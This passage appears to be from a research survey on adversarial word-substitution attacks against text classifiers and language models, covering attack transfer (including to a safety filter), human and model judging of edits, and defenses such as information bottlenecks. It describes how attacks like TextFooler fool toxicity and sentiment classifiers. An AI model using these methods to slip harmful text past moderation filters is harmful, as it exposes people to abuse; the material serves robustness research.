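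*SEP-Attack* tested the rules of Yuan and colleagues on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, with a stricter edit limit of 15% and ten attempts per text. The rules succeeded on 16% to 20% of AG News texts and 12% to 22% of Yelp reviews, while the paper's own method succeeded on 32% to 42% of the AG News texts and 64% to 73% of the Yelp reviews. That method attacks differently weighted combinations of four small classifiers. It gives priority to texts that remain adversarial after another synonym swap, because these are less likely to depend on the exact decision boundary of one network.

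The three language models were probably prompted, not trained on the AG News labels, since their accuracy of 75% to 82% was well below that of the trained classifiers. If so, a chance correlation in the AG News training set should affect them very little. Their errors are more likely to come from associations in the language as a whole, from edits that blur the meaning, or from a general difficulty with odd phrasing. Transfer also depends on whether the second model performs the same task. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) found that attacks on BERT and RoBERTa toxicity classifiers fooled Llama Guard 2, a safety filter, in only 2% to 15% of cases.

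Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent comparison, in *DecisionRobust*, of decision models, which are language models that return a choice, a probability or a score instead of text. They attacked one such model, Jev, to make 10,093 altered versions of 1,332 inputs, and gave the same versions to five others. An attack counted as successful if any version of an input caused an error. For the last column, two further language models also had to answer the altered version correctly.

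| Model | Success rate | Success rate after the label check |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (attacked) | 69.7% | 36.6% |
| KEV | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| AutoTrust | 48.8% | 12.5% |
| OpenJEV | 45.4% | 12.8% |
| Bosun | 38.9% | 22.5% |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9% | 19.5% |

The check removes edits that change the correct answer, but it also removes valid edits that fool either checking model, and those transfer best. The true rate for label-preserving edits therefore probably lies between the two columns.

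AutoTrust's model was trained partly to imitate Jev's answers, so it should have been among the easiest to fool if transfer depended mainly on models learning the same features. Yet it had the lowest transfer rate after the check. It may be more robust in general, and measuring transfer between two copies of it would help test this.

Charmer, an attack that edits single characters, used the most queries and was also the most specific to its target model. It averaged 5,756 queries per text on four of the datasets, compared with 329 for TextFooler. Among altered texts that passed the label check, Charmer fooled Jev on 93.1% of inputs but the other models on only 13% to 28%, while TextFooler fooled Jev on 17.0% and the others on 5% to 13%. Charmer's examples still transferred better than those of any other method.

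Some of that success depended on the question format. Lan and colleagues took texts edited to attack Jev when it had to choose from a list of options, and asked it to judge each option as true or false instead. The attack's success rate fell from 28.7% to 20.3%, although the network and the edited texts were the same.

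## Checking adversarial edits with human judges

A word swap that changes a classifier's answer is evidence of a non-robust feature only if people would still give the text its original label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just" in a review calling a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". BERT went from 84% confident that the review was negative to 99.8% confident that it was positive. BERT followed the meaning correctly if readers also take the new sentence as mild praise, but it made a mistake if they read "just memorable" as "only just memorable" and still consider the review negative. Human judges are needed to tell which is the case because BERT's output is the same in both.

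### Four questions for judges

Researchers have asked judges whether an edited text has the same label as the original, whether it has the same meaning, whether it reads naturally, and whether a computer seems to have altered it. The same edit can pass some of these checks and fail others.

An edit can preserve a passage's meaning but change its correct label. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" does this if the task is to sort passages into modern and early modern English. In sentiment classification, an edit can reverse the meaning of a phrase and leave the correct label unchanged. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a review that calls a film one of the "dullest" the writer has ever seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", but judges still gave the review the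 lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because the rest of it was hostile.

An edit can also make text unnatural without making readers suspicious. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2024), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, discuss an edit that turns "graced" into "gaced". The result is not correct English, but a reader may well take it for a typo.

For non-robust features, the judges' answer about the label matters most. Whether they find the text suspicious matters more for judging how dangerous an attack is. A phishing email has to look genuine, whereas an insult that gets past a filter can still hurt someone who notices the odd wording. Naturalness also affects how to interpret an error, because a classifier may fail on a garbled text only because its training data contained nothing like it.

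### How the wording affects the ratings

Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler's edits preserve the meaning, the grammar and the label people give. Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and an attack based on a genetic algorithm. They recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site, which has a ready-made form for rating how similar two sentences are. They advise against asking for this rating, because people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even if the other words reverse the meaning. They don't report ratings from that form, so the size of the effect is unknown.

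Morris and colleagues showed workers the original and edited texts side by side, highlighted the differences, and asked whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten workers rated each of 100 successful edits for every combination of attack and dataset. The pass mark was an average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, so neither attack generally preserved the meaning by this standard. A grammar checker found new errors in 50% of TextFooler's edits and 32% of the genetic attack's. The workers often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

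Morris and colleagues then used people's ratings to set stricter limits for TextFooler. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between the embeddings of the old and new word from 0.5 to 0.9, based on workers' judgments of word pairs. Workers also judged texts produced at five levels of sentence similarity, and on average they agreed that edits at 0.98 preserved the meaning. The new version of the attack also rejected any edit that introduced a grammatical error.

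| Dataset | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, stricter limits | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, stricter limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | Not rated | Not rated |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | Not rated | Not rated |

The limit on word similarity had the largest effect. Removing it raised the attack's success rate on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%, compared with 28.7% after removing the limit on sentence similarity and 11.6% after removing the grammar check.

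The few edits that remain are better evidence of non-robust features. One changes "film" to "films" in a review that advises readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. This change alone switched BERT's prediction from negative to positive, although the review is still negative.

Part of TextFooler's original success came from how it checks similarity. Hauser and colleagues point out that it compares each new version of a text with the previous version, not the original, so the meaning can drift a little with every swap. When they compared each version with the original at the same thresholds, the success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews.

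### From single swaps to whole texts

Hauser and colleagues based their estimate that 96% to 99% of attacks fail to preserve meaning on ratings of individual word swaps. They attacked BERT on AG News and Yelp reviews with TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE, which, like BERT-Attack, takes its replacements from a language model. For each method, crowd workers used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate 100 word pairs without context and 100 swaps shown in a short excerpt. Ten workers rated each pair and five rated each excerpt.

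| Attack | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, words in context | Swaps in context that passed (average above 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

An attack usually changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues call it valid only if every swap passes. They estimated the share of valid attacks as

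P(valid) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ,

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, and q is the share of swaps that pass. For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word, 5.8% if it changes two and 1.4% if it changes three. Averaged over all attacks, the result is about 4%.

The formula assumes that the swaps in a text pass or fail independently. It would underestimate the share of valid attacks if some texts had many words with good synonyms and others had none. For example, if all the acceptable swaps fell in 24% of the texts, 24% of the attacks would be valid, however many words they changed. Hauser and colleagues expect the formula to overestimate the share instead, because readers are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes, even if each change is acceptable on its own. They would have needed ratings of whole texts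 to find out.

PWWS lost the most when workers saw the context. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) offers an explanation, which is that PWWS looks up synonyms without checking which sense of a word the text uses. In "I highly recommend it", it could replace "recommend" with "urge". Chiang and Lee used software to identify the sense of 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in AG News texts. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% belonged to another sense of the word. Such a replacement damages the meaning but often leaves the topic of a news story clear, as "Chairman Bush" did in the previous section.

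### Asking only for the label

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 participants to judge short reviews from IMDB, MR and Yelp that nine attacks had altered to fool DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Each participant first saw five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time and never two versions of the same text. They marked each text as positive or negative and decided whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later, they saw altered texts next to the originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the edits preserved the meaning.

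| Attack | Label matched the original | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA (genetic algorithm) | 87.5% | 2.58 | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov (greedy search) | 86.8% | 2.09 | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| FGA (faster genetic algorithm) | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| PSO (particle swarm search) | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% |
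| BAE | 55.4% | 1.7 | 50.6% |
| CLARE (language model) | 55.4% | 1.7 | 55.9% |
| All attacks | 71.9% | 2.11 | 60.3% |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | | 21.4% |

The results for BAE and CLARE show why judges need to assess separately whether a text looks suspicious and whether it keeps its original label. Edits from these two attacks were among the least suspicious, but people's labels matched the original only slightly more often than guessing would. Both attacks use a language model to find words that fit the context, and a word of the opposite sentiment often fits just as well. TextFooler's edits looked more suspicious, but the rate at which people's labels matched the original was not significantly different from the rate for unaltered texts.

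Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class. However, people agreed with the dataset's label on only 88.8% of the unaltered texts, compared with 71.9% of the altered ones, so the edits account for only part of the 28%. If every harmful edit reversed the sentiment, and people were as accurate as on unaltered texts, the share of harmful edits would be (88.8 − 71.9)/(88.8 − 11.2), or about 22%. If harmful edits instead left people guessing, the share would be (88.8 − 71.9)/(88.8 − 50), or about 44%. An "unclear" option would have helped to distinguish these cases.

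These results help to explain the conflicting figures in the first section, because a text can lose much of its exact meaning and still be recognisably negative. The volunteers whose answers matched the original label 92.3% of the time judged only the sentiment, while Hauser and colleagues required every swap to preserve the meaning. The studies also used different attacks and datasets, but the same contrast appears for TextFooler. About 4% of its attacks were valid by the strict rule, while 85.9% of labels matched in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues.

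### Degrees of suspicion

Tonni and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate sentences from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the text unaided) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it), instead of asking the yes-or-no question about tampering. The workers gave about 3,000 ratings to MR sentences, some unaltered and some altered by TextFooler, BAE, a genetic attack or an attack that adds typing errors. Unaltered sentences averaged 2.05. Altered sentences averaged 2.23 for the genetic attack, 2.24 for TextFooler, 2.55 for typing errors and 2.68 for BAE.

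The share of altered texts that count as suspicious is 27% if only ratings of 4 and 5 count, and 71% if every rating above 1 counts. Tonni and colleagues note that the higher figure is closer to the 60.3% found by Dyrmishi and colleagues. But the same change of cut-off raises the share for unaltered texts from 17% to 61%, so the gap between altered and unaltered texts is about 10 points either way. Dyrmishi and colleagues found a gap of 39 points. The difference may be partly because they deliberately included many heavily edited texts, with up to 40% of the words changed, and found that suspicion rose with the number of changes.

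Judges' suspicion was almost uncorrelated with six standard measures of similarity between the altered and original texts (correlations between −0.14 and 0.02). Limiting an attack's edits by such measures therefore does little to make the edits less noticeable.

### Edits written by people

The high failure rates of automatic edits might mean that valid adversarial examples hardly exist, or only that the programs are bad at finding them. To investigate, Mozes and colleagues asked 43 crowd workers to attack a RoBERTa classifier by changing single words in IMDB reviews while preserving the meaning and grammar. The workers saw the classifier's new confidence after each attempt.

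The human editors changed the classifier's answer on 48.8% of 170 reviews. They had succeeded on 86% in a practice round that didn't require them to preserve meaning and grammar. A separate group of crowd workers then rated the sentiment of the edited reviews, and by their ratings 58% of the successful edits kept the original sentiment. About 28% of the reviews (0.488 × 0.58) therefore had an edit that changed the classifier's answer and kept the original sentiment.

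Each of these reviews fooled the classifier but not the independent raters, which is enough to show that valid adversarial examples exist. The failure of other edits, by people or programs, does not count against these examples. People's successful, sentiment-preserving edits took 10.9 queries on average, compared with 515 for TextFooler. However, the interface highlighted the most influential words for people, and the 10.9 excludes the extra classifier runs needed to identify them.

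Although they were told to edit faithfully, people made less faithful edits than the automatic attacks did. Anyone who sees the classifier's confidence after every change may be tempted to weaken the sentiment itself, since this reliably works. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) also reports problems with human rewrites. Raters found that statements rewritten by people followed less realistically from the accompanying summaries than those rewritten by a language model, and the researchers excluded 70 of the 293 human rewrites for this reason.

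### Correcting the success rate

Researchers can correct an attack's success rate for invalid edits by multiplying it by the share of successful edits that judges accept. Suppose an attack changes the classifier's answer on 90% of inputs, and judges accept 40% of those edits. The corrected success rate is then 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%. If judges see a random sample of only 100 edits, the 40% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the corrected rate could be from 27% to 45%.

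Even if the judges are always right, 36% is a lower bound on the share of inputs with a valid adversarial example. The judges rejected the edits to another 54% of inputs, but the attack had stopped at the first edit that worked and may have missed a valid one. If a search restricted to valid edits succeeded on half of these inputs, the total would rise to 63%. The attack may also have missed valid edits to the 10% of inputs where it failed.

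Morris and colleagues give an example of this. A review praised a film's "clever bits" but found it only partly satisfying. TextFooler changed the phrase to "clever smithereens", which made BERT classify the review as positive. Under the stricter limits, the attack produced "clever traits" instead, which had the same effect and is much closer to normal English.

The same correction can be applied to all the attacks that Mozes and colleagues compared on the 170 IMDB reviews.

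| Source of the edits | Changed the classifier's answer | Successful edits that kept the sentiment | Valid successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |
| SememePSO (particle swarm search) | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |

The last column is approximate because Mozes and colleagues left out 80 texts with an exactly neutral average rating. TextFooler's 92% is still far above the 13.9% that Morris and colleagues measured on the same dataset under their stricter limits. The two groups attacked different classifiers, but the gap is probably mainly due to their different standards for a valid edit. A long review contains many signs of its sentiment, so it can keep its label even if an edit reverses one of them. Hauser and colleagues found that workers accepted a number of swaps below the 0.9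 threshold, so the stricter limits also exclude some valid edits, and the 13.9% is a lower bound too.

An edit can preserve the correct label and still change a feature that people use. When TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", the review stayed negative and the classifier got it wrong, so the edit meets the definition of an adversarial example. But "neatest" is praise, and a person would also count it in the film's favour. The classifier's mistake was to give that word too much weight against the rest of the review. The change from "film" to "films" is better evidence of a feature that people would not use, because neither form expresses an opinion.

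### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to check the labels. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of judge on texts edited by five attacks that rely only on the classifier's predicted label. On MR, GPT-4o gave the edited texts their original label 61% to 66% of the time, depending on the attack, and ten volunteers did so 63% to 70% of the time. On IMDB, the ranges were 61% to 92% for GPT-4o and 64% to 91% for the volunteers.

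The averages are close, but they come from different sets of edited texts, so they do not show that the judges accept the same edits. Even if two judges each accepted 66 of the same 100 texts, they could agree on as few as 32 of them.

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared a language model's judgements with those of two people, text by text, on whether each of 150 edited texts still meant the same as the original. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68 and 0.64 between the model and each person, and 0.63 between the two people. The model therefore did about as well as another person would have. The comparison did not test judgements of classification labels.

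*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that a language model agreed with people's labels on 86.4% of texts in an existing hate speech dataset and 87.6% of a newer sample. Suppose that 40% of an attack's edits are valid, and that a judge misjudges 13% of the valid edits and 13% of the invalid ones. It would accept 0.4 × 0.87 + 0.6 × 0.13, or about 43% of the edits. That is close to the true 40%, but 18% of the accepted edits would be invalid. This is accurate enough to correct a success rate but not to confirm individual examples of non-robust features.

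The texts in that hate speech study were not adversarial, and a judge's accuracy may be lower on texts designed to fool a classifier. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language model judges' verdicts with human labels on 6,442 samples from tests of attacks on language models. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, though their task was to decide whether a model's response was harmful, which is different from checking a label.

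When a language model judges the edits, its errors may also be related to the features under study. If it shares a non-robust feature with the attacked classifier, it will reject valid edits that fool both. The label check by Lan and colleagues has the same problem. To estimate how many valid edits a judge discards, researchers would need people to label a random sample of the rejected texts as well as the accepted ones.

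## Training a classifier to discard non-robust features

If non-robust features cause a classifier's errors under attack, a classifier that discards them should be harder to fool. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) placed a layer between BERT and its classifier that limits how much information about the text reaches the classifier. Accuracy under attack rose sharply. They concluded that the layer had filtered out the non-robust features, but their evidence for this is much weaker than their evidence for the rise in accuracy.

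### The information bottleneck

An information bottleneck compresses the input while trying to keep whatever helps to predict the label. Let X be the text, Y the label and T the compressed representation that the classifier receives. Training minimises

−I(Y; T) + β · I(X; T),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards information about the label. The second charges for information about the text, and β sets the price.

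Computing these terms exactly is impractical for a neural network. Zhang and colleagues replaced the first with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is low when the correct label gets a high probability. The second requires p(t), the distribution of T over all texts. They used a Gaussian, or bell curve, q(t) in its place, so the loss became

loss = cross-entropy + β · KL( p(t | x) ‖ q(t) ),

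where p(t | x) is the distribution of T for one text, and the KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Averaged over all texts, the KL term exceeds I(X; T) by the divergence between p(t) and q(t), which is never negative. Lowering the term therefore lowers an upper limit on the information kept.

T has a distribution for each text because the layer adds noise. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2021), in *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, describe the mechanism for VIBERT, an earlier bottleneck on BERT. The layer turns BERT's summary of the text into a mean m and a standard deviation s for each coordinate of T, and training adds random noise of that size. If q has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a coordinate costs

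½ (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²).

A coordinate with m = 3 and s = 0.1 distinguishes the text sharply from others and has a penalty of 6.3. With m = 1 and s = 0.5, the penalty is 0.8. With m = 0 and s = 1, the penalty is zero, but the coordinate gives the classifier no information. As β rises, the network keeps only the distinctions that lower the cross-entropy enough to offset their penalty.

Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.1 and gave T 100 coordinates for SST-2 and AG News and 200 for IMDB, compared with 768 in BERT's output. On SST-2, raising β from 0 first improved accuracy under attack and then reduced it. In plots of T, positive and negative reviews formed separate clusters at β = 1 but were close together at β = 5. At β = 10 the boundary was unclear, and accuracy on normal texts had also fallen.

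### Accuracy under attack

In the main tests, TextFooler could change at most 15% of the words, or three words in a 20-word sentence. The last column shows PGD, a form of adversarial training that uses small worst-case shifts of the word embeddings and no bottleneck.

| Test | Normal accuracy, BERT | Normal accuracy, bottleneck | Under attack, BERT | Under attack, bottleneck | Under attack, PGD |
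|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 15% limit | 93.2% | 93.3% | 25.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% |
| AG News, 15% limit | 94.5% | 94.2% | 9.1% | 68.6% | 59.0% |
| IMDB, 15% limit | 91.5% | 91.5% | 0.8% | 52.2% | 35.7% |
| SST-2, no limit | 93.2% | 93.3% | 5.6% | 21.1% | 6.7% |

These were strong results for BERT in 2022, and the bottleneck also helped against three other attacks. With the limit removed on SST-2, the gain was about as large, but TextFooler still fooled the classifier on 77.5% of the sentences it had classified correctly before the attack. Some of those edits probably changed the correct label, but the rest show that the classifier was still often fragile with the bottleneck.

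Nobody appears to have published a test of this model under stronger attacks. Zhao and Mao (2022) provide the nearest independent evidence in *Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Perspective for Adversarial Robustness*, where they attacked VIBERT using TextFooler's default settings. VIBERT raised accuracy under attack from 4.4% to 5.6% on SST-2, from 4.4% to 5.0% on MR and from 1.7% to 2.2% on SNLI. VIBERT was designed for small datasets, and its settings may differ from those of Zhang and colleagues, so these results are not a failed replication. They do show that a bottleneck on BERT's output can leave the classifier almost as vulnerable as before.

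### What the loss removes

Under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, a non-robust feature predicts the label, so a feature unrelated to the label cannot be non-robust. Zhang and colleagues cite this definition, but they describe the layer as removing information unrelated to the task and equate this with removing non-robust features. The loss rewards the network for keeping predictive information and contains no perturbation set, so it cannot distinguish fragile features from robust ones.

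In the example from the first section, a sentiment feature that matches the label 80% of the time carries 0.28 bits of information about it, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The choice between "film" and "movie", which matches the label 60% of the time, carries 0.03 bits. Passing either feature through the layer whole means keeping one bit about the text, which adds 0.1 to the loss when β is 0.1. The layer should therefore keep the sentiment feature and drop the word choice. It drops the word choice because it is a weak predictor of the label, not because an adversary can change it. If the word choice matched the label 80% of the time and the sentiment feature 60%, a layer trained with the same loss would keep the non-robust feature and drop the robust one.

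A bottleneck could still help if most fragile features in text are weak. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that VIBERT reduced overfitting on small datasets, so a bottleneck may also stop a classifier from memorising chance correlations in rare words. They add that a bottleneck may remove a useful feature if other features supply the same information. Either effect could make attacks harder, but neither depends on whether the discarded feature was fragile.

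Training may not produce a classifier that relies only on the robust feature, even when theory favours that solution. In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) built a problem with two numerical features. The first lies between −10 and 10, and its sign always matches the label. The second lies between −1 and 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. A classifier needs only the sign of the first feature, but their bottleneck classifier also used the second, so an attacker could exploit it by shifting that feature by 1. They suggest several possible causes, including the approximations in the loss, and point out that the loss doesn't penalise errors on altered inputs.

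Other training methods target word substitutions. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) defines the allowed synonym swaps and adds a penalty on how quickly the network's outputs can change with its inputs. The penalty discourages sensitivity in general and doesn't identify particular features.

### More accuracy under attack from the same features

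A classifier can become more accurate under attack even when its features don't change. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, multiplied a trained classifier's outputs by a large factor before converting them to probabilities. This made the classifier extremely confident without changing any predicted label. On the MR dataset, its accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 17.8% to 54.4%.

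The attack failed because it relies on small changes in probability. Suppose deleting a word lowers the log-odds of the predicted label from 3 to 2.5. The probability falls from 95.3% to 92.4%, and TextFooler uses this drop to measure how much the word matters. If the outputs are 20 times larger, the log-odds fall from 60 to 50, and both probabilities round to 1 at ordinary computer precision, so TextFooler cannot rank the words. When Raina and colleagues rescaled the outputs to sensible values, searched for adversarial examples and gave these to the overconfident classifier, its accuracy returned to 17.8%.

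Zhang and colleagues report no such check, so it is unclear how much of their gain would remain after one. Korshunova and colleagues found that a similar problem had inflated earlier results for bottlenecks in image classifiers. On images of handwritten digits, accuracy under attack fell to zero when they restarted the attack from enough random points. The results on CIFAR-10 were less clear, because the best bottleneck network kept 15.8% accuracy under their strongest attacks, while ordinary networks fell to zero.

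Real gains can also come from methods that do not filter features. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) raised the temperature during training by dividing BERT's outputs by 10, which pushes the network to separate the labels more widely. Accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler rose from 6.6% to 41.6%. Wang and Lin describe no recalibration, so part of this gain may also be an illusion. Raina and colleagues did recalibrate when they tested the technique on MR at a much higher temperature, and accuracy still rose from 18.8% to 26.8%. Training at a different temperature may change which features a network learns, but the method does not select fragile ones for removal.

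### The significance score

Zhang and colleagues also looked for direct evidence that their model relied on better features. They deleted each word in turn by setting its embedding to zero, and measured how much the probability of the sentence's label dropped. To score each word, they divided its drop by the sum of the absolute changes for all words in the sentence. SST-2 includes human sentiment labels for individual words, so they could add up the scores of the words whose sentiment matched that of the whole sentence.

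Suppose that in the negative review "a joyless film", zeroing "joyless" lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.30, zeroing "film" lowers it by 0.05, and zeroing "a" raises it by 0.05. The absolute changes add up to 0.40. "Joyless" is the only word that people labelled negative, so the sentence's score is 0.30/0.40, or 75%.

| Texts altered by TextFooler | Model | Significance score | Accuracy |
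|---|---|---|---|
| All | BERT | −7.9% | 2.7% |
| All | Bottleneck | 4.6% | 37.1% |
| 200 selected sentences | BERT | −3.6% | 7.3% |
| 200 selected sentences | Bottleneck | 23.7% | 92.0% |

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the score rises with accuracy "by definition". When a classifier calls a negative review positive, the negative words have usually lost their influence on its prediction. The score therefore largely reflects the bottleneck model's lower error rate. If TextFooler produced these texts by attacking ordinary BERT, as BERT's 2.7% accuracy suggests, the comparison is further biased against BERT, because the attack chose its edits to weaken BERT's response to the correct cues.

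The clearest difference between the models comes from 200 selected sentences, which the bottleneck model classified correctly 92% of the time and BERT almost never. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose them. A fairer comparison would use normal reviews, on which the two models are equally accurate, or altered reviews that both classify correctly. A higher score on those reviews would still show only that the bottleneck model responds more to sentiment words such as "terrible", and it could still change its answer when "film" becomes "films".

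### Specifying what to discard

Zhao and Mao tried to separate robust from non-robust features explicitly. They added adversarial examples to the training data and gave BERT two output codes. They trained one code to predict the task label and the other to distinguish normal texts from attacked ones. They used a further network to minimize the information the codes shared, and the classifier used only the first code. On MR, this raised accuracy under TextFooler from 4.4% to 19.3%, compared with 7.1% for ordinary training on adversarial examples. Accuracy also rose under some attacks absent from training, including PWWS, where it went from 9.3% to 24.6%.

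This method uses examples of what an adversary can do. But signs of tampering, such as misspellings and rare synonyms, don't necessarily predict sentiment, so the second code may contain few non-robust features in the strict sense. Zhao and Mao checked the separation with plots and accuracy figures, and their plots of the supposedly robust code still showed texts grouped partly by whether they had been attacked.

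Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, fixed what the network would discard before training. For each text, they found the direction that accounts for most of the variation among the word vectors in BERT's last layer, and subtracted it:

X ← X − (X v₁) v₁ᵀ,

where X holds the word vectors as rows and v₁ is the direction. Accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler rose from 6.3% to 30.4%, and normal accuracy fell from 92.1% to 90.9%. The method did less for Qwen2.5, a newer generative model, which went from 5.7% to 9.1%. The rule is precise, but it is geometric. It doesn't say which patterns in the text the direction represents, or whether they are fragile.

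The table compares these methods on SST-2 under TextFooler without the 15% limit. Each group trained its own BERT, so small differences between rows mean little. Label smoothing trains the network on labels that give the correct class slightly less than 100% probability.

| Method | Tested by | BERT alone | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Zhang and colleagues | 5.6% | 21.1% |
| Earlier bottleneck (VIBERT) | Zhao and Mao | 4.4% | 5.6% |
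| Separate codes | Zhao and Mao | 4.4% | 17.8% |
| Main direction removed | Wang, Xiao and colleagues | 6.3% | 30.4% |
| Label smoothing | Wang and Lin | 6.6% | 12.3% |
| Raised training temperature | Wang and Lin | 6.6% | 41.6% |

The largest gain came from a method that isn't designed to remove features, so the size of a gain doesn't reliably show whether a network has discarded any features.

### Testing whether a feature is gone

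To support the claim that a bottleneck filters out non-robust features, researchers would have to identify some of these features before training. They could start with edits that fool ordinary BERT but human judges accept, such as "film" to "films", and confirm that the choice of word predicts the label in new reviews. Ravuru and Srivastava show how to write such patterns as rules that a program can check.

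The next step is to test whether the feature is still present in T, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one property from a network's internal representation. The probe has to be retrained after the removal, because an old probe can fail even when the information is still there. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed the directions that encode which language a text is in from several language models. In one test, the accuracy of probes trained before the removal fell to between 24% and 36% on three of the models, but new probes still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time.

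Noise makes it harder to probe a bottleneck. VIBERT adds noise during training but gives its classifier the noise-free mean at test time. The mean can contain details that the noise had hidden, so the probe's input should be exactly what the classifier receives during an attack.

A probe could succeed even if the classifier did not use the feature. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) therefore tests for use by removing the internal features that a probe relies on and comparing the effect with that of removing an equal number of random ones. A failed probe is more informative here than a successful one, because the classifier is unlikely to use a feature that a well-trained probe cannot find in the same input.

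The last step is to restore the discarded feature. *Association Restoration Test* (2026) does this with networks trained to unlearn a shortcut, to find out whether the shortcut is gone or only hidden. For a text classifier, researchers could let the choice between "film" and "films" bypass the bottleneck, retrain the final layer and repeat the attack. If the bottleneck had worked by discarding this feature, attacks that swap these two words should start to succeed again. As a control, researchers would also need to restore an equally predictive feature that synonym swaps cannot change, because any extra information that bypasses the bottleneck might weaken the defence.

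No 2025 or 2026 study of text appears to have taken all of these steps. Ravuru and Srivastava come closest, but they judged their retrained classifier by its worst-group accuracy, which doesn't show whether the classifier is harder for an adversary to fool.

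## Switching off attention heads and reading internal features

A bottleneck removes information from a whole representation at once, so it is hard to tell what was removed. Researchers can instead switch off one internal part of a classifier at a time and measure the effect. Furniturewala and Zubiaga did this in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (September 2025, since revised). They found that removing a single part of a toxicity classifier made most of the previously successful attacks on one dataset fail. But much of that improvement probably came from the mix of toxic and non-toxic texts in the test.

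### Zeroing one head at a time

BERT and RoBERTa are transformers, networks that keep a list of numbers for each token of a text and update it in every layer. Attention heads carry information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give every token in the text, combines their information using those weights, and adds the result to the token's list. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. In simplified form, one layer computes

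H′ = H + (sum of the heads' outputs), H_next = H′ + MLP(H′),

where H holds the lists for all tokens. Because the layer only adds up the heads' outputs, researchers can replace one of them with zeros and let the rest of the network run as usual. This is called zero-ablation. Unlike deleting a word, it leaves the text unchanged, but a head rarely outputs zeros in normal use, so the change may disturb later layers in ways unrelated to the head's function.

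Furniturewala and Zubiaga proceeded as follows.

1. Train BERT and RoBERTa, with 144 heads each, on two datasets. Jigsaw contains comments that people wrote on Wikipedia. ToxiGen contains statements about 13 minority groups that the language model GPT-3 wrote.
2. Zero each head in turn on 10,000 unaltered texts, half of them toxic. A head is crucial if the loss rises.
3. Attack 7,400 texts per classifier. The attack uses gradients to shift the word embeddings, then substitutes the nearest real tokens. In one example, changing "observations" to "terms" in "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles" made a classifier call the comment non-toxic.
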